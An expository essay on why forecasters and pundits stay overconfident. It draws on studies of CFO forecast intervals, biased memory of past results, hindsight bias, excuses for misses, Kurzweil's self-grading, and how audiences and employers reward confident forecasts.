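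In 4,643 cases, the same CFO made another forecast a year later, when the result of the first was known. After adjusting for differences between people and between survey dates, the researchers found that CFOs narrowed their intervals by about 5.6 points after a hit and widened them by about 2.0 after a miss. *Managerial Recalibration*, an unfinished earlier draft (Boutros, Graham and Harvey, 2018), reports smaller unadjusted changes of 2.8 points of narrowing and 1.7 of widening.

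Success appears to have changed the CFOs' confidence more than failure did, as self-attribution bias implies. But some of the difference follows from how rarely their intervals contained the actual outcome. If only about 30% do, the average width can stay about the same only if intervals narrow more than twice as much after each hit as they widen after each miss.

The CFOs whose intervals hit had also started with much wider ones, with a median width of 18 points, compared with 9 for those that missed. Everyone in the same survey was forecasting the same return, so whether an interval hit depended only on its position and width. An unusually wide interval was more likely to hit, and the same person's next one was likely to be narrower anyway. This may be why the estimated effect grew when the researchers compared people within the same survey.

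Among CFOs with one hit and one miss in successive forecasts, those who hit first ended up with intervals 2.8 points narrower than they started with, while those who missed first ended up with intervals 2.4 points wider. Boutros and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the CFOs held their beliefs at the time of each result, but those who hit first may simply have started with unusually wide intervals.

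Other results are harder to explain by regression. The researchers grouped CFOs by the average width of their first four intervals. After later misses, those who had started with intervals under 10 points wide widened them by only 0.3 points, while those who had started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4. Regression toward the group average would have widened the narrowest intervals most. The difference is some evidence that less confident people take more notice of a miss, though people with wide intervals may also vary them more.

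About half of the CFOs who missed gave a wider interval the next time. Those wider intervals contained the actual result 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the intervals of CFOs who missed but didn't widen theirs. Widening helped, but not nearly enough to reach 80%.

### When growing confidence is the correct response

It can be right to narrow an interval after a hit. In the 2018 draft's model, forecasters judge how uncertain the market is by averaging past squared errors. If the latest squared error is below that average, the average falls and the next interval should be narrower, while an error above the average should make the next interval wider.

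A forecaster should become more confident after an error smaller than one standard deviation and less confident after a larger one. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval extends about 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the best guess, and a 90% interval extends about 1.64. A result between one standard deviation and the edge of the interval therefore counts as a hit but should lower the forecaster's confidence. Such results make up about 15% of a calibrated forecaster's hits with 80% intervals and about 24% with 90% intervals. A forecaster who records only "right" or "wrong" will treat all of them as good news.

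A calibrated forecaster has nothing to correct on average, so narrowing intervals after hits and widening them after misses should cancel out over time. Since 90% intervals produce nine hits for every miss when they are calibrated, the widening after a miss has to be about nine times as large as the narrowing after a hit. A forecaster who starts out calibrated but adjusts by the same amount after both will become severely overconfident, because the intervals will keep narrowing on average until about half of them miss.

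A forecaster's earlier record matters more than the latest result in deciding how wide the next interval should be. Deaves and colleagues considered the objection that a hit is good evidence of skill and so justifies a narrower interval. They checked the earlier records of forecasters who had just hit and found that the group's average hit rate was between 31% and 65%, depending on the month. If errors follow a bell curve, someone whose 90% intervals hit half the time needs intervals about 2.4 times as wide. One more hit hardly changes that, since it raises a record of 10 hits in 20 only to 11 in 21.

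In 17 of 24 months, the forecasters who had just hit were right more often the following month than those who had just missed. A forecaster who hit could therefore fairly conclude that he or she was probably doing better than colleagues who had missed. But those colleagues were overconfident, so doing better than them did not justify narrowing an interval that was already too narrow.

People can also become more confident than their ability warrants without favouring good news. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues tested this with 410 people in Paris and Montreal, who solved anagrams at up to three levels. Anyone who failed a level had to leave, so everyone still playing had passed every level so far. After passing the first, easy level, players could stop with €10 or try the second. They would get €4 if they failed it and €14 if they passed, with the chance to try for €26 at the third.

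A player who planned to stop after the second level needed at least a 60% chance of passing it to make going on worthwhile. Even a player who was sure to pass the third level needed at least a 27% chance of passing the second. Of the 102 players in the lowest third by ability who had passed the first level, about 55 (54%) went on, and only five of them passed the second. Some may have continued for the challenge rather than the money. But the players also stated their chances of success before, during and after the first level, and the researchers found that people on average learned to be overconfident faster than they learned their true ability.

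Lévy-Garboua and colleagues explain this with a model that doesn't assume self-attribution bias, because people in it give equal weight to signs of success and signs of failure. They start out unsure how good they are and judge their chances by cues that differ from what actually predicts success. Passing the first level was an encouraging cue, but about three-quarters of the lowest-ability group passed it.

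## How forecasters remember and grade their own record

Forecasters can learn from their record only if they know which forecasts were wrong. Most keep count in their heads, so their estimate of their error rate depends on which errors they count.

Forecasters can undercount their errors for several reasons. The claim may have been too vague to be proved wrong. The forecaster may forget the miss, or wrongly remember having expected what happened. Or the forecaster may remember the miss but excuse it.

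Suppose a commentator makes 100 predictions and 60 come true. Ten of the 40 misses were worded so vaguely that the commentator never notices they failed. The commentator then forgets 30% of the hits and 40% of the other misses, wrongly remembers having doubted three misses all along, and excuses five more as nearly right.

| | Hits counted | Misses counted | Apparent hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
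| Full record | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Without the vague failures | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| After forgetting | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| After misremembering earlier beliefs | 42 | 15 | 74% |
| After excuses | 42 | 10 | 81% |

This commentator will expect about 19 errors in the next 100 predictions and make about 40. The forgetting rates are close to those Walters and Fernbach (2021) measured for investors' gains and losses in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*. The other numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

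### Claims too vague to fail

A vague prediction can count as a hit but seldom as a miss. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), a database of predictions from the technology forum Hacker News, matches current news with earlier predictions. In November 2026 it matched Bitcoin's fall below $60,000 with the prediction that "Bitcoin will crash in 2026". The forecaster did not define a crash, so a smaller fall might have counted too. Another matched prediction, that Jensen Huang would "eventually" return as chief executive of Nvidia, had no deadline, so it could hardly have been proved wrong.

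Mouynes found the same habit in banks' year-ahead outlooks, and calls statements such as "AI is a risk" themes rather than forecasts. In *futurist predictions*, Luu graded several well-known futurists but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

Leaving vague claims out of a record is fair if the forecaster leaves out the vague claims that came true as well as those that failed. If 15 of the commentator's 60 hits were as vague as the ten unnoticed failures, dropping all 25 would leave 45 hits in 75 predictions, which is still 60%.

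### How people remember their misses

If people simply lost track of their past results, they should misremember them as worse about as often as better. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, tested this with 239 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter the chain ranks its managers and pays bonuses based on rank, with a median of about 22% of base salary. Each manager gets a table with the full ranking and discusses the results with a senior manager.

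In late 2015 the researchers asked the managers to recall their rank in a tournament whose results they had learned roughly two months earlier. Answers within ten places of the real rank earned $1.50 and counted as accurate. 56% of managers made flattering errors and 24% made unflattering ones, and the average recalled rank was more than 30 places better than the real one. Managers who had finished near the top remembered their rank accurately, so the number was not especially hard to remember. The results were similar when the researchers excluded the worst fifth of managers, who had little room to recall a rank worse than their real one.

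Managers also predicted which fifth of the ranking they would reach that quarter, for a prize of about $22. They showed overplacement, with 47% predicting a higher fifth than they reached and only 17% predicting a lower one. Managers with at least two years in the job were no more accurate than newer ones, with about 35% of predictions correct in each group.

Managers with flattering memories of their past results were about 20 percentage points more likely than other managers to predict a better result than their record justified. People with a high opinion of themselves may overestimate both their past and future results, so this difference doesn't establish that memory caused the predictions.

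In one study by Walters and Fernbach, 144 private investors listed from memory up to ten trades that had affected their portfolios most in the first half of 2020, then made the list again from their account statements. They had forgotten 39.7% of the losing trades and 29.9% of the winning ones. They also remembered an average return of 30.6%, when the actual average was 27.0%. Investors who showed more of either error expected to beat the market by more.

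The forgetting had only a moderate effect overall. About 26% of all the listed trades lost money, compared with about 23% of the ones investors remembered. Forgetting at these rates would make a hit rate of 60% look like 64%, so it could explain only part of a gap like the 12-point one Tetlock found among political experts.

Walters and Fernbach then tested whether seeing the real record would reduce overconfidence. They recruited 366 investors through online forums and randomly assigned some to look up the returns on the two stocks that had affected their portfolios most in 2018. The rest looked up which two sectors they had invested in most. Those who had seen their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.2 for the others. At a dollar a trade, they also wanted to make fewer trades, 13.2 a month compared with 16.4.

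This is better evidence that memory matters, because investors were randomly assigned to see their returns or not. But Walters and Fernbach acknowledge that looking at the returns may have worked by lowering investors' opinion of themselves rather than by correcting their memories. Most of the overconfidence also remained after investors saw their returns. They add that biased memory probably can't explain why people are too sure of their answers to trivia questions or give ranges that are too narrow.

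In *Investor Memory*, Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2024) had participants, mostly students in Hamburg, choose between a safe bond and a risky stock, then watch 12 gains and losses on the stock appear one at a time. Some recalled them immediately and others a week later. After a week, the 74 people who had chosen the stock remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred.

That amounts to 0.9 extra gains and 0.7 missing losses. Someone who had seen six of each would remember about 57% gains. People who answered immediately made errors about a third as large, so most of the bias developed during the week.

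In a second experiment, with students at Oxford and Berkeley, only people who had chosen their stock showed this bias, not those who received one at random. This suggests that the choosers were protecting their opinion of their own judgment. In a third experiment, people bet on whether they had chosen the better of two stocks. Those who relied on week-old memories were more confident than those who could see the outcomes on the screen, even when the outcomes pointed to a bad choice.

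The people in these three studies were store managers, private investors, students and paid online participants, not public commentators, and their results were clearer than a commentator's usually are. Commentators get no quarterly table of their misses, which should make forgetting easier, but critics can look up what they published. So it's plausible that commentators also remember their records as better than they were, but these studies can't establish by how much.

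In *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed retail investors in China and compared their answers with their trading records. The investors recalled their past more positively when the market was rising. According to VoxChina's *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, negative memories dominate in downturns and make investors pessimistic. A forecaster in the middle of a bad run may therefore remember too many misses.

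### Hindsight bias

Even forecasters who remember an event clearly may misremember what they expected. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the original experiments in 1975. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

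Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who weren't told the outcome. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave it too high a chance. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected them.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The researchers later asked them to recall those estimates, and most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

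If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance but, after it happened, remembers having said 50%, the squared error used in the Brier score appears to be 0.25 instead of the actual 0.49. If past events seem more predictable than they were, the forecaster may also expect future events to be that predictable.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found hindsight bias among experts who were much more like public commentators than Fischhoff's students were. They often remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and the hedgehogs did this more than the foxes. Tetlock could detect the bias only because he had a record of the original probabilities.

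### Excusing the misses

Tetlock also collected the arguments experts used to explain why a failed forecast did not count against them. All of these arguments can be valid in the right circumstances.

| Defence | Example | When it is fair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conditions never arose | The reforms would have worked, but the government abandoned them | The forecaster named the conditions beforehand |
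| An outside shock intervened | A pandemic upset a growth forecast | The forecast excluded such shocks, or its probabilities allowed for them |
| It almost happened | Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by about one percentage point | The forecaster also counts narrow hits as near misses |
| Right but early | The predicted crash came two years late | The exact date mattered little, and the forecaster had set a limit on the delay |
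| Unlikely things happen | An outcome with a 10% chance occurred | Such outcomes occur about 10% of the time over the whole record |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody could have foreseen the result | The forecaster had expressed that much uncertainty at the time |
| It was the right mistake | Overestimating an enemy was safer than underestimating it | The forecaster is defending the advice, not the probability |

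Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed were more likely to argue that the outcome could easily have gone the other way than experts whose forecasts had come true. Applying this argument only to misses inflates the hit rate. Suppose a forecaster has 60 hits and 40 misses, and ten of each could easily have gone the other way. Counting the close misses as hits raises the hit rate from 60% to 70%. Counting the close hits as misses too brings it back to 60%.

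Grading a forecast as "right but early" needs particular care, because many events will happen eventually. If the chance of a recession starting is 15% each year, someone who predicts one within a year has a 15% chance of being right. Allowing five years raises that chance to 56% without any improvement in skill.

A delay can also make a forecast useless. Mouynes notes that the consensus was that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in 2026, but it didn't. People who waited for cheaper loans before buying a house now pay $314 more a month for the same median-priced home, and a cut in 2028 would not make the forecast right for them. A delay of a few months matters much less in a ten-year forecast about a technology that nobody needed by a particular date.

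### Ray Kurzweil's two scores

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made many forecasts for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 of them and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied predictions about AI, organised and published an outside assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the book's forecasts into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated the statements separately.

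| | Kurzweil's own score | Armstrong's nine volunteers | Youtopia volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements | 147 | 172 | 172 |
| Right or mostly right | 86% | 42% | 30% |
| Wrong or mostly wrong | 2% | 46% | 57% |
| In between or undecided | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Kurzweil graded predictions as "essentially correct" when they were only a few years from coming true, arguing that the book's forecasts were for decades rather than exact years. Only 12 predictions got this grade, and without them Kurzweil's score would still be 78%, so this allowance for timing explains little of the gap.

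How forecasters interpret words such as "common" probably explains more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counts this as correct, citing iPods worn as pins and small computers carried in pockets, among other examples. He also counts as correct a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, because a few such products existed and the prediction did not say they would be widespread. The second reading is fair, but it makes the prediction much less impressive.

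The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, with local roads still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so the forecast got half marks despite being wrong about the more interesting part. Kurzweil's own count has varied too. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites a self-assessment in which he counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% combined.

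Kurzweil complained that critics pick out the failures and leave out the successes. Armstrong guarded against this in *Assessing Kurzweil* by giving each volunteer all the statements in a random order. The volunteers may still have made factual mistakes, such as not knowing that an obscure product already existed. But the two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points, while the score Kurzweil gave himself was 44 points above the more generous group's.

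Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". This seems right, since 42% may be a good result for specific claims about technology ten years ahead. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist also rated his own record highly, grading 66% of his forecasts as correct and another 22% as "essentially correct".

The same book also contained predictions for 2019. Volunteers who graded those judged more than half strongly wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Longer-range forecasts are usually harder, so a lower score was to be expected. But Kurzweil's 86% would have been a much worse guide to the 2019 predictions than the volunteers' 42%.

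### Outside graders in 2026

Outside graders have less reason to flatter the forecaster, but their grading rules also affect the score. By late November 2026, HN Predictions had extracted 14,035 measurable forecasts from Hacker News and graded 5,807 of them. About 41% of the graded forecasts came fully true, and counting the partly true ones as hits would raise the figure to about 53%.

Grading forecasts before their deadlines can also inflate accuracy. Of the forecasts due by 2029, HN Predictions has marked 162 as true and seven as false, with 3,876 pending. The resulting 96% accuracy is misleading because a forecast that something will happen by 2029 can come true early but usually can't fail until the deadline. Leaving out everything due after 2025 lowers the overall accuracy only from 41% to 39%, because forecasts graded early are still a small share of the total. The effect would be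 much larger for a forecaster who had made mostly long-range predictions and graded them halfway through.

HN Predictions also gives equal credit to forecasts made a week before an event and those made years ahead. One of its matched predictions, from 12 November 2026, was that the AI company Anthropic would probably go public that month, and the company went public seven days later. These figures describe a forum rather than a person, and a hit rate alone can't show overconfidence.

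Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, instead had a language model read ten-year-old discussions on the same forum and judge which comments were prescient. This method captures insight that a strict list of dated claims would miss, but it measures how wise a comment looks in hindsight rather than how often its writer was right.

Forecasters usually score lower when only their prominent predictions are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by mid-August only one of the five settled ones had come true. The correct one was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the misses included a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. People probably notice bold predictions more than cautious ones, so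 this sample is a poor guide to the forecasters' other work, and five results are too few for a reliable hit rate.

Mouynes's finding that 16% of year-ahead outlooks named the event that later moved markets also depends on her rule. An outlook that listed many risks had more chances to name the right one. If an informed reader could list 60 plausible risks and an outlook named ten of them at random, it would include the right one about 17% of the time. We would need to know how many risks each outlook named, and how many plausible risks there were to choose from, to tell whether 16% was better than guessing.

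The rule is also harsh on an outlook that sensibly left out an event that had a 2% chance of happening. Mouynes found that only three calls explained how the event would affect an investor's portfolio. That criticism is fairer, because the institutions could have explained this for any risk they named, however unlikely.

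## What audiences and employers reward

Most of the evidence suggests that audiences and employers prefer forecasters who sound sure. Public forecasting may therefore attract people who are already overconfident and teach others to sound overconfident too. If audiences and employers instead kept count of errors and preferred forecasters who knew their limits, forecasters who misremember their own records could still learn their error rates from them.

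### Famous experts, hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock found that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who got little public attention, according to a passage of *Expert Political Judgment* quoted in The New Atlantis. Louis Menand, in a summary of the book that appears in the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future*, writes that an expert's accuracy falls as self-confidence and fame rise.

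Among stock market forecasters, fame seems unrelated to accuracy. The investment site CXO Advisory counted Google search results for 60 of them in July 2011 and found a correlation of −0.05 between those counts and the forecasters' accuracy. But famous forecasters can be more overconfident without being less accurate. If famous and obscure forecasters are both right 60% of the time, but the famous ones are 80% sure and the obscure ones 70%, the famous ones are overconfident by 20 percentage points and the obscure ones by 10.

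Tetlock's explanation relies on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who have one big idea (libertarianism or Marxism, for example), and foxes, who are more eclectic. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and tended to say "moreover" where foxes said "however". Many experts were a bit of both.

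In Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock imagines a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other describes forces for and against change and concludes that things will most likely stay the same. The producer will presumably book the first, although the second is the better forecaster on average.

The most extreme cases of overconfidence were people who predicted booms or disasters. Tetlock reports in *The problem with punditry* that "boomsters" gave their optimistic ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them came true. "Doomsters" gave their bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% came true.

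Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* also reports that experts with more balanced thinking, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). These correlations are moderate. If all these traits follow bell curves, about 62% of the more balanced half would be less overconfident than the median expert, and about 59% would be less prominent. With no correlation, both figures would be 50%.

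Tetlock thinks causation between overconfidence and fame runs in both directions. Overconfident experts may become famous because they are more quotable or keener to seek attention. Fame could also make experts overconfident, if being treated as authorities convinces them that they are, or if they come to believe what they have been saying on air. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same experts' confidence before and after they became well known.

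### What Twitter followers rewarded

Producers might book confident guests because viewers want them, or only because producers think viewers do. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) tried to find out which by studying Twitter, where people choose for themselves whom to follow. They picked sport because a prediction about a game is clearly right or wrong by a known date.

Starting a week before the 2012 baseball play-offs, researchers collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned a team or its city, then used pattern-matching software to find 1.6 million predictions among them. They measured confidence using an existing ranking of verb strength. A prediction that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, while a prediction that it would "beat" the other did not. People who claimed sports expertise counted as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, and as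 amateurs otherwise.

Smith and Wooten then estimated how pundits' accuracy and confidence related to their number of followers, controlling for the age of the account, how often they tweeted and how much they engaged with others.

| Estimated gain in followers | Professionals | Amateurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For perfect accuracy | 3.5% | 7% |
| For constant confidence | almost 17% | almost 20% |

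On these estimates, a professional with 10,000 followers would gain about 350 by predicting every game correctly and almost 1,700 by always sounding confident, which is also much easier to do.

Smith and Wooten conclude that demand for confidence comes from the audience and not from the media, because the amateurs had no network or newspaper to please. It is reasonable to conclude that the demand comes from the audience, since audiences seem to reward confidence even when no producer is involved. But producers could still add to the effect, for instance by booking guests who are more confident than viewers would choose themselves.

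The comparison between accuracy and confidence is less secure. ESPN's account made only 27 predictions in the data, and 41% were right. If many accounts each guessed 27 games by tossing a coin, about a quarter would score below 40% or above 60%. Followers would be sensible to ignore differences that chance could produce, and the noise probably makes accuracy look less valuable than a long record of real skill would be. The verbs are also an imperfect measure of confidence. Someone who says a team will "destroy" its opponent may be predicting a large margin of victory, or just writing a livelier tweet. Most accounts gained their followers before the play-offs, so people who were already popular may have felt freer to use strong language.

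### Sounding sure and being sure

Smith and Wooten acknowledge that they measured how confident pundits sounded and could not tell how confident the pundits actually were. A pundit who says a team is certain to win might privately put the chance at 60%. That pundit misleads the audience but would not be surprised to be wrong four times in ten.

The experts Tetlock studied gave their probabilities anonymously, so they had no public to impress. Yet events they called 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time, he told Knowledge at Wharton. This is much better evidence than public forecasts that experts really are too confident in their predictions, although some may have wanted to impress the researchers.

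Paying clients can narrow the gap between the confidence a forecaster states and the confidence he feels. Adrian Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's fund-manager clients. In *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007), he recalls that clients often asked whether a forecast was the bank's opinion or his own. They would ignore a forecast if he presented the outcome as unlikely but worth thinking about. The most reliable way for a forecaster to satisfy such clients is to believe the forecast.

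The clients had a decent reason to want hedgehogs. Each followed several forecasters, and Tschoegl and Armstrong summarize their approach as consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog. Suppose the foxes predict growth of 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.0% and 2.2%, and the hedgehogs predict −1% and 5%. The average is 2.0% with or without the hedgehogs. But the standard deviation is about 0.1 points for the foxes alone and 1.7 points for all six, and the wider spread gives the client a better idea of what could go wrong. A hedgehog who moved toward the consensus would be useless to such a client. So the client pays for a forecast that will usually be wrong, but the hedgehog still has to defend it as if it were probably right.

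The economist John Cochrane offers a different defence in Cato Unbound, arguing that hedgehogs are better at predicting what a policy would cause, because a few principles are more useful there than a mass of detail. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would end in stagflation (high inflation with high unemployment). One famous success, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence about hedgehogs in general. But Cochrane points out that Friedman did not publish quarterly inflation forecasts, because he thought nobody knew such details. People with one big idea therefore don't have to be overconfident, if they make only the forecasts that the idea supports.

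### Publishing numbers that forecasters don't believe

Forecasters can also have good reasons to publish a number that differs from their best guess. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) model economists who all have the same information and agree on the chance of every outcome. Employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. Only those who predict the outcome exactly get publicity, and they share it equally.

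Suppose there are 100 economists, and they all believe the chances of next year's growth rates are those in the table's second column.

| Growth | Chance | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | If only publicity pays | If both pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 2% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 62 |
| 3% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 4% | 10% | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Economists rewarded only for accuracy would all predict 2%, because that is the average outcome and gives the smallest expected squared error. If the only reward is publicity, split equally among those who predict correctly, an economist who joins 99 others at 2% has a 40% chance of getting a hundredth of the reward, while one who alone predicts 4% has a 10% chance of getting all of it. So economists spread out until no one can gain by changing their forecast. Ten predict 4%, each with a 10% chance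 of a tenth of the reward, and forty predict 2%, each with a 40% chance of a fortieth. Both forecasts are worth 1% of the reward on average, and the spread of forecasts matches the probabilities that everyone privately accepts.

When both pay, the number of economists who choose a forecast x points from the average is proportional to

f(x) / (k + rx²)

where f(x) is the chance of that outcome, r is the weight employers give to accuracy relative to publicity, and k adjusts until the numbers add up to the total. The last column shows the case in which r equals k. Economists one point from the average then need twice the expected publicity of those at the centre to make up for their larger expected errors.

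The forecasters in this example could look overconfident from their public forecasts, even though none of them is. If they all published their best guesses, 40% of the forecasts would be right on average. If they were rewarded only for publicity, 26% would be. A researcher who assumed that every published forecast was a sincere best guess, held with 40% confidence, would wrongly conclude that the forecasters were overconfident by 14 percentage points.

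Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth made between 1976 and 1995 for Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that honours its most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Economists at banks and industrial companies, whose employers presumably need accurate forecasts for planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest. Straying reduced accuracy. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

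An older explanation, which Laster and colleagues attribute to Ehrbeck and Waldmann, is that forecasters ignore the consensus because they are overconfident. The differences between industries don't rule this out, since people with unusual faith in their own views may be more likely to set up their own businesses. Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour "necessarily indirect". The same forecaster may well be both overconfident and strategic.

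Concern for reputation can keep forecasts too close to the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 2% growth, an economist's private information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The economist's best guess is then 3%. Clients who expect an honest forecast would infer from 3% that the private information pointed to 4%. But the economist expects growth of 3%, and would look better informed if the private information seemed to have pointed to 3%. Publishing 2.5%, halfway between the consensus and 3%, gives that impression. Clients who understand this incentive will stop taking the exact figure at face value, and theory predicts that forecasts will then convey only roughly what the economist knows.

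*Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests for accuracy and bias in a single model. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested the part about reputation in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported their information more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. When one outcome is very likely from the start, someone with contrary information will often still expect it, and will look better by reporting that outcome. Participants also departed from the standard theory in some ways.

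In public forecasts, forecasters trying to win a contest can therefore look more confident in their own information than they are, while those protecting a reputation can look less confident. In a survey that includes both, these distortions could partly cancel out. Collecting probabilities anonymously and scoring them by a rule that rewards honesty avoids most of this problem.

### How overconfidence can help someone rise

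Overconfident people may also reach prominent positions because they try harder. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026), in *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, model a promotion contest with two semifinals and a final. Three of the four players are incumbents whose ability everyone knows. The fourth is a newcomer whose ability is either high or low, and nobody, including the newcomer, knows which. The chance that player 1 beats player 2 is

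θ₁a₁ / (θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂)

where θ is ability and a is effort. Effort is costly, and only the winner of the final gets the prize. An overconfident newcomer overestimates the chance of having high ability. The incumbents know this, and the newcomer thinks they are the ones who are mistaken.

Suppose each incumbent's ability is 1 and the newcomer's is either 2 or ½. If both semifinalists try equally hard, a high-ability newcomer wins two-thirds of the time and a low-ability one wins one-third of the time. A win therefore doubles the odds that the newcomer has high ability. The table shows how this affects a newcomer who starts out 20 points too confident.

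| True chance of high ability | Newcomer's estimate | Correct estimate after a win | Newcomer's estimate after a win | Change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 46% | 20 to 28 points |
| 32% | 52% | 48% | 68% | None |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 89% | 20 to 14 points |

The newcomer applies Bayes' rule correctly in every row, but starts from the wrong estimate. An early success therefore increases overconfidence in people who are unlikely to be talented, because they read too much into a win that was probably luck. It reduces overconfidence in people who probably are talented, because they were already nearly certain of their talent and their confidence can rise only slightly. In Gervais and Odean's model, by contrast, people give their successes too much weight.

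Overconfidence also affects effort. With these abilities, the newcomer tries harder than the incumbent in the semifinal if they believe their chance of having high ability is above about 42%. If the real chance is 25%, an unbiased newcomer tries less hard than the incumbent, while one who believes it is 45% tries slightly harder. Solving the model for these two cases gives the following chances of winning.

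| | Unbiased newcomer | Overconfident newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semifinal | 37.2% | 42.4% |
| Final, if reached | 47.2% | 46.6% |
| Whole contest | 17.5% | 19.7% |

The chance of winning the final falls a little because more low-ability newcomers reach it through extra effort. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that the gain in the semifinal outweighs this loss whenever the two possible abilities multiply to 1, as 2 and ½ do. In their simulations, the gain also outweighed the loss when the product was 0.75 or 1.5.

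A single contest has a small effect. If half of all newcomers had this 20-point bias and the rest were unbiased, about 53% of the newcomers who won would be biased. Repeated contests could produce a larger difference. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris offer the model as one explanation for an earlier estimate that about 40% of chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies, are overconfident. They don't test it on data, and becoming a well-known commentator is only loosely like winning a promotion. But it's plausible that people who overrate their talent write more articles and accept more invitations, and become better known as a result.

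### When audiences see the mistake

Confidence can hurt a source's credibility when the source turns out to be wrong. In experiments published in 2007 and 2008, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses. Without other information, people found confident witnesses more credible. But an error did more damage to witnesses who had been sure of the mistaken testimony than to those who had admitted being unsure, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. When people had to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, they judged credibility by how well each witness's confidence had matched the facts, not by confidence or accuracy alone.

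Overconfident commentators would lose their following if television audiences behaved like this, but viewers may find errors harder to notice. The participants in these experiments learned about the error soon enough to compare it with what the witness had said. A commentator's forecast may be too vague to be proved wrong. Even if it is specific, viewers may have to wait years to find out whether it was right, and then remember both the forecast and how sure the commentator sounded.

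The press doesn't usually help forecasters judge their own error rates. Laster and colleagues note that business publications rely on economists for free forecasts, so reporters have strong incentives to celebrate the best forecaster and avoid drawing attention to the worst. Business Week printed a profile and photograph of the winner. An economist who makes bold forecasts can therefore hope for free publicity if one succeeds and expect little embarrassment if it fails.

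In 2013, Smith and Wooten described PunditTracker, a new website that graded 120 American pundits from A to F. It gave an F to Jim Cramer, a television stock picker. A week before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008, he had told viewers it was fine. Smith and Wooten still described him as well known and popular. The site gave credit for accuracy and for correct predictions that had seemed unlikely. Crediting unlikely predictions is fair to people who see what others miss, but it also gives pundits another reason to be bold. Viewers also can't tell from such a grade how far to discount a pundit's confidence.

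Tetlock argues that without a trusted scorekeeper, even people who care about accuracy can't easily tell that they lose it when they switch from a boring fox to a charismatic hedgehog. With reliable scores, they might switch back, and pundits might become humbler.

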